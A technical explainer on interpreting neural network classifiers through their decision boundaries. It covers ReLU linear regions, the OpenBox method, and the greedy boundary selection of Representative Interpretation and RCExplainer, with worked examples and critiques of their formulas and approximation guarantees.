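# Choosing representative decision boundaries to explain neural network classifications

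## How a trained network divides its feature space

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a molecule, to one of a fixed set of classes. Explaining a classifier by its decision boundaries means describing the surfaces that separate inputs in one class from those in another. A network of practical size has far too many of these surfaces to list, so explanation methods of this kind sample some of them and keep a few that together enclose a large group of inputs with the same label.

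A few decision boundaries may explain why a classifier gives the same label to a whole group of inputs. Most explanation methods instead take one input at a time. A typical one shades the pixels that mattered most for the label "dog" in a single photograph. In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue that such explanations are highly sensitive to noise in that image and do not carry over to other images. Their system, Representative Interpretation, looks for boundaries that many similar photographs share. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to networks that classify graphs, in a system called RCExplainer.

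### From an input to a label

The image classifiers that Lam and colleagues study have two parts. The first consists of convolution layers, which detect local patterns, such as an edge or a patch of fur, wherever they occur in the image. The last convolution layer outputs a long list of numbers called the feature map. Feature space is the space of all such lists, with one dimension for each number, so each image corresponds to a point in it. The second part, the head, consists of fully connected layers that turn this point into one score per class. If ψ(x) is the feature map of image x and G is the head, the whole network F is F(x) = G(ψ(x)).

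The network predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers pass the scores through a softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one and can serve as probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so it doesn't affect where the decision boundaries lie.

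Each unit inside the head computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses the activation function max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is active when its output is positive. Both systems require ReLU or another activation function made of straight pieces, so they do not cover heads that use a smooth curve such as the sigmoid.

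Bajaj and colleagues work in feature space because, they say, the outputs of the last convolution layer carry more meaning and less noise than the raw input. However, boundaries in feature space describe only what the head does with a point, not how the convolution layers mapped the image to that point.

### How ReLU units cut up the space

A hyperplane is the set of points at which a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant equals zero. In two dimensions it is a line, and in three it is a plane. Every ReLU unit has a hyperplane that separates the inputs for which the unit is active from those for which it is inactive.

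Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, illustrate this with a layer of three units over a plane with coordinates x₁ and x₂:

- α = max(0, 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6)
- β = max(0, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8)
- γ = max(0, 3x₂ − 5)

At the point (1, 1) the three sums are 1.0, 3.2 and −2, so α and β are active and γ is not. The layer computes the same linear formula (strictly an affine one, since it includes constants) at every point with this pattern of active units. A set of points that share a pattern is called a linear region. Three units allow eight patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, and in this example the three units are never all inactive. Each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which may extend to infinity. A network that computes one linear function in each of many such regions is called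 a piecewise linear network.

Later layers divide the regions further. A second-layer unit's boundary is a flat hyperplane in the space of the first layer's outputs. In the original plane, this boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because the formula that maps the plane to those outputs changes there.

Most of these cuts do not separate classes. Suppose β is the score for "cat" and α + γ is the score for "dog". The decision boundary is the set of points where the two scores are equal. Where α and β are active and γ is not, the boundary lies on the line 3.2x₁ − 1.2x₂ = 4.2. Above x₂ = 5/3, γ becomes active and the boundary lies on 3.2x₁ + 1.8x₂ = 9.2. Higher up, α becomes inactive and the boundary lies on 0.9x₁ + 3.7x₂ = 9.8. The boundary therefore has three straight pieces. The other four linear regions contain no part of it, so each has a single label throughout.

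Extending any of the three pieces in both directions gives a full line, or more generally a hyperplane, which is called a linear boundary. Sometimes only part of a linear boundary separates the classes. For example, the first line extends upwards to a point near (2.44, 3), where both sides are classified as "dog".

In this small case, three boundaries explain the label completely. A point is labeled "cat" exactly when it lies on the cat side of all three lines, whichever units are active. The dog region is not convex, so no single convex polytope can contain all the dog points without also containing cat points.

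### Decision regions and coverage

Lam and colleagues draw a similar picture with photographs. Feature space is again a plane, and a broken line separates the dog images from the cat images. One dog image is the input to explain. The rest are reference images, which the method uses to measure how widely an explanation applies. The method picks three of the available linear boundaries that form a triangle around the input. The triangle contains as many dog images as possible and no cat images.

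The triangle is the decision region, and it covers every image whose feature map falls inside it. Coverage is the number or share of images inside. If the collection has 50 dogs and the triangle covers 40 of them, its coverage is 40 images, or 80 percent of the dogs. Lam and colleagues measure how representative an explanation is by the number of reference images it covers, and they search for an explanation that covers as many as possible.

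Huchette and colleagues use "decision region" to mean all the inputs that receive a given class, which in a ReLU network form a union of polytopes and may lie in several separate places. Lam and colleagues and Bajaj and colleagues use it to mean one convex polytope, as this report does from here on. A decision region also differs from a linear region. The cat territory in the worked example covers all or part of four linear regions, because the lines that merely switch units on and off do not bound it.

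### Why the methods sample boundaries

Listing every linear boundary of the head and choosing the best subset would be ideal, but there can be too many to list. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four ReLU units per layer whose output is a zigzag with four linear pieces after one layer, sixteen after two and 4^L after L layers. The number of regions can also grow exponentially with width, since a single layer of n units can create up to 2^n regions if its input has at least n dimensions. With 100 units and 100 features, that allows about 10³⁰ regions.

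Real networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum, at least when the input has few dimensions. In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) counted the regions of a network with three layers of 32 units and two-dimensional inputs. They found about 1,150 before training and up to roughly 4,400 during it, compared with 2⁹⁶ conceivable patterns for the 96 units. This gap is little evidence about feature space, however, because two-dimensional inputs keep the count small and feature space has many more dimensions. Huchette and colleagues report a result by Hanin and Rolnick that bounds the average number of regions in randomly initialised networks. If the network has more units than input dimensions, the bound grows like the number of units raised to the power of the number of dimensions, divided by a factorial. Otherwise, the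 bound is exponential in the number of units.

Only some linear regions contain a piece of the decision boundary, so they are also, strictly speaking, the wrong thing to count. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) counted both linear regions and boundary pieces in small networks with two-dimensional inputs and averaged the counts over ten training runs.

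| Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| two layers of 10 units | 43 | 190 |
| two layers of 30 units | 377 | 1,915 |

There are about a fifth as many boundary pieces as regions in both cases. Bajaj and colleagues write that the number of linear boundaries is exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case, but the work they cite concerns linear regions, so the true number of boundaries may be a good deal smaller.

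Nobody has yet offered a practical way to list the boundary pieces of a large network. Piwek and colleagues say that their exact method is impractical for large models, and that the computation it needs grows especially with depth and input dimension. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting linear regions is NP-hard and #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count well is hard. Their theorems are about regions and do not settle how hard it is to list boundary pieces.

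So both systems compute only a sample of the linear boundaries, one from each of a modest number of inputs, using a formula from OpenBox, a 2018 explanation method. These boundaries form the candidate pool. Lam and colleagues used a pool of 50 in all their experiments. Even 50 candidates have about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to try one by one, so both systems build their selection greedily, adding one boundary at a time.

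A method that uses every boundary can restrict a decision region to inputs of one predicted class. If it uses only a sample of the boundaries, the sample may lack the one needed to exclude some inputs with a different predicted class, such as a particular group of cats. Both systems therefore include a tolerance, δ, which is the number of such inputs a region may contain.

### Graphs as inputs

A graph neural network takes in a set of nodes, the edges that join them and a list of numbers describing each node. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. An adjacency matrix records the structure, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Graph convolution layers pass information along the edges, so each atom's numbers come to depend on its neighbours. For graph classification, the result is one list of numbers for the whole graph, called its embedding. A head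 of fully connected layers turns the embedding into a probability for each class, such as "mutagenic" and "not mutagenic". The embedding replaces the image's feature map, and the geometry of hyperplanes and polytopes stays the same. But the explanation is now a small set of edges whose removal should change the prediction, which makes RCExplainer's explanations counterfactual. The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) points out that the method does not cover adding edges or changing the numbers on the nodes.

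### Two measures called fidelity

Researchers use "fidelity" for two different quantities when they judge explanations, and a good value of one does not imply a good value of the other.

Each decision region has a label, and the regions' agreement with the network is the share of the inputs they cover for which that label matches the network's prediction. If regions cover 200 images and their labels match the network's predictions on 196 of them, agreement is 98 percent. Lam and colleagues call this measure ACU-MD. It does not depend on what the images actually show, so if ten of the 196 are cats that the network labels as dogs, agreement is still 98 percent.

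Bajaj and colleagues measure the confidence drop, which is how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls when the explanation, a part of the input, is removed. Suppose a network gives a molecule with 25 bonds a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic, and removing the five bonds in the explanation lowers that probability to 0.31. The confidence drop is 0.61. Removing more bonds can in itself produce a larger drop, so Bajaj and colleagues compare methods only at equal sparsity, the share of edges (here, bonds) left after the removal, which is 80 percent in this example. A drop doesn't always change the label. If the probability had fallen only to 0.55, the drop would have been 0.37, and a network with two classes would still have classified the molecule as mutagenic.

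## OpenBox: reading a linear boundary from a single input

Within one linear region, a piecewise linear network is an ordinary linear classifier, because each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. OpenBox writes out that classifier for any given input. Chu, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) to explain whole networks. Lam and colleagues and Bajaj and colleagues later used OpenBox to derive their formula for a candidate boundary. Three of the OpenBox researchers also worked on both 2021 systems.

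### A network as a list of linear classifiers

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let U and a be the weights and constants of the hidden layer, and V and c those of the output layer. For an input x, the hidden units' sums are Ux + a. Let r be a list with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. ReLU multiplies each sum by its entry in r, so the class scores are

V(r ∘ (Ux + a)) + c

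where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. As long as r stays the same, this expands to Mx + m, where M is a constant matrix and m a constant list. In a deeper network the same substitution works layer by layer, and M is the product of all the weight matrices with the inactive units struck out. Other piecewise linear activations need only a small change: each unit multiplies its sum by the slope of the piece it is on and adds that piece's constant.

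Chu and colleagues call the list of unit states a configuration. They prove that each linear region is a convex polytope by working through the layers in order. A unit in the first hidden layer is in a given state exactly when a linear function of x falls within a certain interval. Given those states, the sums in the next layer are also linear in x, and so on up to the last hidden layer. A configuration is therefore equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, at most two for each hidden unit.

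OpenBox records the configuration of each training input in turn. For each new configuration, it computes M and m and stores them with the inequalities that bound the polytope. For a given network, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of training inputs times the number of features in each. The explanation of a prediction is the row of M for the class in question, whose entries show how strongly each feature counts for or against that class.

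### What "exact" and "consistent" mean

Chu and colleagues call an explanation exact if the explaining model is mathematically equivalent to the network. The full list of linear classifiers meets this standard because it defines the same function as the network. OpenBox stores classifiers only for the configurations that the training inputs reach, so it has to add one whenever a later input has a new configuration.

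Consistency means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. OpenBox guarantees this only within a linear region, where all inputs share one classifier. Two nearly identical images on either side of a region's edge can receive different explanations.

The experiments used small two-class networks and three data sets. One was a set of 20,000 points in a plane. The other two, each with 8,000 training images, came from Fashion MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 grayscale pictures of clothing. One paired ankle boots with bags, and the other paired coats with pullovers. Chu and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network on each data set, along with a second version whose training favoured weights that are non-negative and mostly zero, and then counted the configurations.

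| Data set | Hidden units | Conceivable configurations | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | about 4.2 million | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

They compared OpenBox with LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On 600 test images from each clothing pair, OpenBox matched the network's probabilities exactly on every image. LIME's predictions differed from the network's somewhat for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some lay outside the range from zero to one. The algebra guarantees OpenBox's exact match, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation is correct.

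The consistency test is more informative, because its result doesn't follow from the algebra. Chu and colleagues compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. OpenBox scored 1 on about half the images, so even in networks this small, the rest had a nearest neighbour with a different explanation. LIME scored lower than OpenBox throughout.

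They also set the most heavily weighted pixels of each image to zero. Zeroing the pixels OpenBox chose changed the predicted probability more than zeroing those LIME chose, and changed the label of more images. This is better evidence that the weights matter to the network, although the test covered only the constrained networks and two pairs of clothing classes.

Exact explanations weren't always easy to read. For coats and pullovers, the ordinary network's weights formed a cluttered picture, while the constrained network's weights clearly marked the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulder of a pullover. The constrained network's test accuracy was almost the same, at 86.7 percent against 86.8 for the ordinary network.

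Lam and colleagues object that an OpenBox explanation applies only to a very small neighbourhood of the input. This objection doesn't hold for the constrained network for coats and pullovers, where one linear region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, but that network had only ten hidden units. A larger network can have far more regions, with only a few images in each, which is why the 2021 systems look for regions bounded by class boundaries instead of by the lines where units switch on and off.

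### The formula for a candidate boundary

Both systems apply the OpenBox idea to the head alone, with a point t in feature space as its input. Suppose that t₀ is the feature map of a sampled image, and that classes i and j have the highest and second-highest scores there. In the linear region around t₀, the two scores are Mᵢ·t + mᵢ and Mⱼ·t + mⱼ, where Mᵢ and Mⱼ are rows of M. Their difference is

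(Mᵢ − Mⱼ)·t + (mᵢ − mⱼ)

The gradient of this difference is Mᵢ − Mⱼ, which becomes w. The constant mᵢ − mⱼ becomes b, and it equals the difference at t₀ minus w·t₀. The formula is therefore:

- w = the gradient, at t₀, of the top score minus the second score
- b = the top score minus the second score at t₀, minus w·t₀

The candidate boundary is the hyperplane w·t + b = 0, where the two linear formulas give equal scores. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives w directly, so there is no need to compute the whole matrix M.

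In the cat and dog example with units α, β and γ, the point t₀ = (1, 1) has a cat score of 3.2 and a dog score of 1.0. The difference is 2.2, and its gradient w is (−3.2, 1.2). Since w·t₀ is −2.0, b is 2.2 − (−2.0) = 4.2. The hyperplane is 3.2x₁ − 1.2x₂ = 4.2, which is one of the three true boundaries.

The formula should use the raw scores, before softmax, as Lam and colleagues define it. Bajaj and colleagues define the head's output as a probability distribution, which, taken literally, puts the hyperplane in the wrong place. With two classes and a score difference of d, the correct hyperplane lies where the linear formula for that difference has fallen by d. Using probabilities places it where the same formula has fallen by sinh(d), which is (eᵈ − e⁻ᵈ)/2. The hyperplane is then about 1.8 times as far from the sample as it should be for d = 2, and about 15 times as far for d = 5. Code that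 uses the raw scores avoids this error, even if the paper's notation uses probabilities.

### When the hyperplane is not a boundary

The resulting hyperplane is where the scores would be equal if the linear formula at t₀ applied everywhere. But the formula applies only inside one linear region, and the hyperplane may lie entirely outside it. The derivation therefore doesn't support the claim by Lam and colleagues that for any image this hyperplane "is exactly a linear boundary" of the head, or the same claim by Bajaj and colleagues for any input graph.

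A calculation with one feature and two hidden units shows what can go wrong. Let the score of class A be 1 + ReLU(t) and the score of class B be 3·ReLU(t − 2). The difference is

d(t) = 1 + ReLU(t) − 3·ReLU(t − 2)

The value of d is 1 for negative t, 1 + t for t between 0 and 2, and 7 − 2t for t above 2. The network predicts A below t = 3.5 and B above it, so 3.5 is the only boundary. The formula gives three different results at three points that the network labels A.

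| Sampled t | d(t) | w | b | Resulting hyperplane | Is it a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 7 | t = 3.5 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | t = −1 | no, d is 1 there |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | no |

If the samples were spread evenly between −1 and 5, half of them would give the true boundary, a third would give the false one at −1, and a sixth would give no boundary.

The cat and dog example has the same problem. Of its seven linear regions, the three that contain part of the decision boundary yield the three true boundaries. The other four yield lines that aren't class boundaries. In three of these four, only one unit is active, and the formula returns the line where that unit switches off. In the fourth, where α and γ are active and β is not, it returns 2.3x₁ + 1.1x₂ = 4.4, which is neither a class boundary nor a switching line.

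With three or more classes, a third class may have the highest score where the top two are equal. Suppose the scores are 4 − t for A, t − 1 for B and 0 for C. At t = 0 the top two classes are A and C, so the formula puts the boundary at t = 4. But B scores 3 there and has the highest score on both sides of that point. A's real boundary is at t = 2.5, where its score equals B's. This can happen even in a head with no hidden units.

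An observation in the OpenBox paper itself undercuts the 2021 claim. Chu and colleagues note that if the decision boundary does not cross a polytope, the polytope contains only one class, and its linear classifier captures features common to that class. Most polytopes may well be of this kind. The small networks that Piwek and colleagues studied had about five linear regions for every boundary piece. That ratio doesn't give the share of false candidates in practice, because linear regions differ in size and real inputs are not spread evenly over them.

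A false boundary doesn't necessarily spoil a decision region. Both systems choose boundaries by counting how many inputs of each class, as predicted by the network, each boundary excludes. In the one-feature example, the false boundary at −1 leaves all the B inputs on the same side as the sample at t = 1, so it excludes none of them and there is no reason to choose it. In the cat and dog example, however, a sample from the region where only γ is active gives the line x₂ = 5/3, which excludes many cats and some dogs, so it could be chosen. The region's coverage and its agreement with the network would still be measured correctly, but it would be wrong to describe that side of the region as a place where the network switches from dog to cat.

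### Moving the sample to the boundary first

A simple remedy is to find a point where the prediction changes and apply the formula there. Four of the researchers included such a step in a patent application they filed in October 2020, *Methods, Systems, and Media for Deep Neural Network Interpretation via Rule Extraction* (Lam, Chu and colleagues, 2022). The claimed method starts with the feature map of a seed image in one class and the feature maps of several contrasting images in another. For each contrasting image, it runs a binary search between that image's feature map and the seed's to obtain w and b.

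A binary search repeatedly halves the segment between two points and keeps a half whose ends have different labels. In the one-feature example, the search might start with a seed at t = 1 and a contrasting input at t = 5. The network labels the midpoint, 3, as A, so the search continues between 3 and 5. The formula already gives 3.5 at both of these ends. In general, once the search reaches a linear region that contains the crossing point, the hyperplane passes through a point where the prediction actually changes.

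The 2021 papers don't mention a binary search where they present the formula. They describe sampling reference images or training graphs and applying the formula to each one. The patent application doesn't show whether either system's released code runs the search first. If the code does, its candidates are real boundaries and only the papers' wording is wrong. If it applies the formula directly to the samples, the candidate pool may include false boundaries, and a pool of 50 may contain fewer than 50 useful candidates.

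In either case, it would be enough to check whether each candidate's hyperplane contains a point, within the sample's linear region, where the two classes have equal scores and no other class scores higher. This is a linear programming problem, which can be solved efficiently. Extracting the entire boundary would also avoid the difficulty. Pukowski and Lu (2023) do this for ReLU networks with BoundEx, an analytical method they present as a visualization tool for networks trained on low-dimensional data.

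### Smooth activation functions

The derivation also requires the head to be exactly linear around the sample. A head that uses GELU, an activation function common in transformers, does not meet this requirement. GELU multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than u, which gives a smooth curve resembling ReLU. The formula still produces a hyperplane, but it uses a tangent to a curved function, so the result depends on the sample's exact position.

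Replacing ReLU with GELU in the one-feature example moves the true boundary to about 3.63. The formula then gives 3.66 from a sample at t = 3 and 4.06 from a sample at t = 2.5, whereas with ReLU it gives exactly 3.5 from both. With GELU, the error is smaller for the sample closer to the boundary. In many dimensions, the boundary itself can be curved, so even a hyperplane computed at a point on the boundary may match it only near that point. Chu and colleagues left smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh to future work.

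### Heads with few distinct boundaries

A different problem arises if the head is a single linear layer, because each class then has one linear formula that applies everywhere in feature space. Any two classes can share only one boundary, so a head with C classes has at most C(C − 1)/2 distinct boundaries, which is 6 for four classes and 28 for eight. With two classes, every sample gives the same boundary, so a pool of 50 candidates would contain 50 copies of one hyperplane and leave nothing to select.

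This limit matters because most of the published tests use data with two classes. Three of the four image data sets that Lam and colleagues used have two classes, and the fourth has four. Their classifiers are VGG-19 networks, whose standard design ends in three fully connected layers, so the limit doesn't apply if they kept that head. Five of the seven data sets that Bajaj and colleagues used have two classes. They report using three graph convolution layers but don't give the depth of the head. If the head was a single linear layer, the size of the candidate pool could not have made a difference on those five data sets.

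Having hidden units doesn't guarantee a variety of boundaries either. In a two-class network, all samples from the same linear region give the same hyperplane, so there can't be more distinct candidates than linear regions. The constrained boots-and-bags network of Chu and colleagues had three regions that contained training images, and one of them held 7,988 of the 8,000 images. If we drew 50 images at random, there is about a 93 percent chance that they would all fall in that region and yield a single candidate. For the constrained coats-and-pullovers network, the chance is about 45 percent. These networks work on raw pixels and are far smaller than the head of VGG-19, so the figures don't carry over to it. Still, a test of pool size needs to report both the number of samples and the number of distinct boundaries, since many samples can give the same boundary.

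## Representative Interpretation: selecting boundaries around one image

Representative Interpretation explains one prediction at a time. It selects boundaries from the candidate pool to form a decision region around the image being explained, x. Suppose the network labels x "dog".

### The covering problem

The feature map of x lies on one side of each hyperplane. Choosing a boundary excludes the images on the other side. The decision region is the set of points on x's side of every chosen boundary, so one boundary is enough to exclude an image. With no boundaries chosen, the region is all of feature space and covers every reference image.

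Lam and colleagues look for the subset of the pool that covers as many reference images as possible while admitting at most δ images that the network assigns to another class. Let Q be the pool, R the set of reference images, D the reference images whose predicted class differs from x's, and P the chosen boundaries. Writing P ∩ R for the images in R that the region covers, and vertical bars for the number of images in a set, the problem is:

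maximise |P ∩ R| over all subsets P of Q, subject to |P ∩ D| ≤ δ

They call this a co-clustering problem because a solution picks a group of images and a group of boundaries at the same time. The problem requires no human labels, since the network's predictions determine which images belong to D. Below, "same-class" and "other-class" refer to these predictions.

All that matters about an image's position is which side of each hyperplane it falls on. For their larger data sets, Lam and colleagues draw 2,500 reference images from each class. With two classes and 50 candidate hyperplanes, recording the sides takes a table of 250,000 entries, which can be reused for every x. The rest of the search uses only lists of excluded images, not the region's shape or size. A region may therefore extend far into parts of feature space that contain no reference images, where its label is untested.

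### Why the tolerance depends on the image

If some cats lie on x's side of all 50 candidate boundaries, no subset of the pool can exclude them. Lam and colleagues write τ(x) for the number of such images, which they can find by counting. This is the smallest number of other-class images that any region around x can contain, and choosing the entire pool always achieves it. They set δ to τ(x) because any lower value would leave the problem without a solution.

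With this choice, the constraint requires the selected boundaries to exclude every other-class image that any candidate can exclude. All valid regions then contain the same τ(x) other-class images, so maximising total coverage is the same as maximising the number of same-class images covered.

It also means that x and the pool determine δ, so a user can't set it to reflect how many errors they would accept. Adding candidates can only lower δ or leave it unchanged, and a lower δ can shrink the region. If a new candidate is the only one that separates a particular cat from x, the region has to use that candidate, however many dogs it cuts off. With a larger δ, the region could keep both the cat and the dogs.

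### Excluded images and diminishing returns

The selection method relies on a property called submodularity. Let f be a function that gives a number for each set of boundaries. It is submodular if adding a boundary h to a set A raises f by at least as much as adding h to any larger set B that contains A:

f(A ∪ {h}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {h}) − f(B)

This must hold whenever A is part of B and h is not in B. In other words, each addition brings diminishing returns.

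The number of excluded images is submodular. When a boundary h is added to a set of chosen boundaries, it newly excludes only the images on its far side that the set did not already exclude. If the set is enlarged first, h newly excludes the same number of images or fewer. Lam and colleagues use this argument to prove submodularity both for all reference images and for other-class images alone. The count is also monotone, meaning adding a boundary never reduces it. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives the same result for set-cover functions in general, which count the items in the union of several sets.

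The number of covered images falls as boundaries are added, and a given boundary lowers it by less when more boundaries are already in place. Lam and colleagues therefore restate the problem as excluding as few reference images as possible while excluding at least |D| − δ other-class images. Since both counts are submodular, this is a submodular cost submodular cover problem. Crawford, Kuhnle and Thai (2019) describe this class of problems as NP-hard in *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle*.

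### The greedy rule

The method adds one boundary at a time, as follows:

1. Start with no boundaries, so that the region covers every reference image, and set δ to τ(x).
2. For each unused candidate, count the reference images it would newly exclude, and count how many of those are other-class images. Divide the first number by the second.
3. Add the candidate with the smallest ratio.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the region covers no more than δ other-class images.

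A candidate that loses s same-class images and removes o other-class images has a ratio of (s + o)/o = 1 + s/o. The rule therefore picks the candidate that loses the fewest dogs for each cat it removes. The lowest possible ratio is 1, for a candidate that removes cats and loses no dogs.

A candidate that removes no other-class images has a denominator of zero, so a program has to skip it. There is always at least one usable candidate until the process ends, because δ equals the number of images that no candidate can exclude.

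If several candidates have a numerator of zero, Lam and colleagues break the tie by choosing the one with the largest denominator. But their numerator counts all newly excluded images, including those from other classes, so whenever it is zero, the denominator is also zero. The rule makes sense if "numerator" means the number of same-class images lost, and the example below uses that meaning.

The process takes at most one round per candidate. With 50 candidates and 5,000 reference images, it checks whether a boundary excludes an image at most about 6.4 million times, which a computer can do very quickly.

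### An example with four candidates

Take ten same-class reference images, s1 to s10, and six other-class images, o1 to o6. The pool has four candidates.

| Candidate | Other-class images excluded | Same-class images excluded | Ratio in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | o1, o2, o3 | s1 | 4/3 |
| B | o3, o4, o5 | none | 1 |
| C | o1, o2 | s2, s3 | 2 |
| D | o4, o5 | none | 1 |

No candidate excludes o6, so δ is 1. In the first round, B and D tie with a ratio of 1. B is chosen under the tie rule because it removes three images, while D removes two.

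After B, the region still contains o1, o2 and o6. Candidate A would now remove o1 and o2 and lose s1, for a ratio of 3/2. A excludes four images on its own, but B has already excluded one of them, o3. C would remove the same two other-class images and lose s2 and s3, so its ratio is still 2. D would remove nothing. The rule picks A, which leaves o6 as the only other-class image, and the process stops.

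The final region covers nine same-class images and o6, so its agreement with the network is 90 percent. No valid region does better. Only A and C exclude o1 and o2, so every valid region needs one of them. A also excludes one same-class image, and C excludes two.

Without the tie rule, the process might have selected D first. B would then have had a ratio of 1 for removing o3, and A would have followed. The region would have covered the same images with three boundaries instead of two. D would have been redundant, since B excludes everything D excludes.

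The greedy rule can also miss the best region. Suppose a different pool has just two candidates and four other-class images, all cats. Candidate E removes all four cats and loses two dogs, for a ratio of 6/4. Candidate F removes three of the cats and loses one dog that E keeps, for a ratio of 4/3. The rule picks F first and must then add E to remove the fourth cat, losing three dogs in total instead of the two that E alone would lose. A final pass that discards redundant boundaries would remove F and recover the dog lost to it, but the published algorithm has no such pass.

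### When a covered image becomes the input

The result can depend heavily on which image is the input. For example, the region around x covers s2, but candidate C separates s2 from x. When s2 is the input, C therefore keeps only s2, s3, o1 and o2, and excludes all the reference images on x's side, including o6.

Every other-class image now has a candidate that excludes it, so δ falls from 1 to 0. Only C excludes o6, so every valid region must include C, which removes s1 and s4 to s10. The region also needs A to exclude o1 and o2, and it covers only s2 and s3. With a tolerance of 1, the region that covers nine same-class images would have been valid for s2.

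So an explanation that applies to many images isn't necessarily the one the method would produce for each of them. OpenBox gives all the inputs in a linear region the same explanation, but Representative Interpretation doesn't guarantee this for the images in a decision region. In the example, the strict choice of δ excludes one stray image but also reduces coverage from nine same-class images to two.

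### What the approximation guarantees say

An approximation guarantee limits how far a method's answer can fall short of the best one. When the aim is to minimise a quantity, a factor of 2 means the method's result is at most twice the minimum.

Wolsey proved the basic guarantee for greedy covering with additive costs in 1982. Iyer and Bilmes (2013) state it in *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* as a greedy cost of at most H(d) times the minimum, where H(d) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. For boundary selection, d is the largest number of other-class images that any single candidate excludes. The factor H(d) is about 1.83 for d = 3 and about 8.4 for d = 2,500.

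Two boundaries can exclude the same image, so a set of boundaries may exclude fewer images than the sum of their separate counts. Crawford and colleagues measure this overlap with a number ρ. For any set of candidates, the sum of the numbers of images that each excludes separately is divided by the number of different images that they exclude together, and ρ is the largest such ratio over all sets. In the four-candidate example, ρ is 5/3, from B and D, which exclude three images and two images separately but only three together. If 50 boundaries between dogs and cats all exclude much the same cats, ρ could come close to 50.

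Crawford and colleagues report that in 2010 Wan and others extended the greedy guarantee to submodular costs, with a factor of ρ times a logarithm. The theorem by Crawford and colleagues gives a similar factor and also allows for errors in the counts. Iyer and Bilmes analyse a different method, which repeatedly replaces the true cost with a simpler additive one and solves the resulting problem greedily. The factor for this method depends on how much the candidates overlap. The table shows what these results give for 50 candidates when d is 2,500 and the counts are exact.

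| Result | Type of cost | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolsey (1982) | additive | H(d) | 8.4 |
| Crawford and colleagues | submodular | ρ(ln d + 2) | 9.8 to 491 |
| Iyer and Bilmes | submodular | from H(d) to 50·H(d) | 8.4 to 420 |

None of these results strictly covers the rule that Lam and colleagues use. Crawford and colleagues analyse a greedy rule that divides the number of newly removed other-class images by the candidate's stand-alone cost, whereas Lam and colleagues count only the cost that the candidate adds to the boundaries already chosen. In the four-candidate example, A and C each exclude four images on their own, and after B is chosen, each would remove two more other-class images. The stand-alone rule therefore ranks them equally and could pick C, which loses an extra dog. Lam and colleagues' rule ranks A above C, but the proof for the stand-alone rule doesn't apply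 to it as stated.

### Images lost and images covered

Even a guarantee that applied would barely constrain coverage, because it limits the number of images excluded. Suppose there are 2,500 dogs and 2,500 cats, x is a dog, and δ is close to zero. Every valid region must exclude nearly all the cats, so it excludes between about 2,500 and 5,000 images. Every valid region, even one that covers almost no dogs, therefore excludes at most about twice the minimum number, so a guaranteed factor of 8.4 rules none of them out.

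Even a much better factor would still give a weak guarantee. Suppose the best region excludes 2,750 images, including 250 dogs, and so covers 90 percent of the dogs. A method with a guaranteed factor of 1.5 could exclude 4,125 images, including 1,625 dogs, and its region would then cover only 35 percent of the dogs.

A bound on the number of dogs lost would be more useful, and finding one fits the form of Red-Blue Set Cover, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every blue element and as few red elements as possible. If each candidate's set consists of the images it excludes, then the other-class images that some candidate can exclude are blue and the same-class images are red. *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian, 2023) gives an algorithm whose approximation factor grows like the cube root of the number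 of sets, multiplied by logarithms of the numbers of red and blue elements. For 50 sets the cube root is about 3.7, but with 2,500 elements of each colour the logarithms multiply it by nearly 300. If the best region lost 250 dogs, such a factor would again allow a region that covers no dogs.

A much better general guarantee is unlikely. Chlamtáč and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than roughly the fourth root of the number of sets. Some geometric versions are easier, such as points and unit squares in a plane, where efficient algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired. Feature space is not easier in the worst case. The standard VGG-19 feature map has more than 25,000 numbers, far more than the 5,000 reference images, and in a space with that many dimensions a hyperplane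 can usually separate any subset of the points from the rest.

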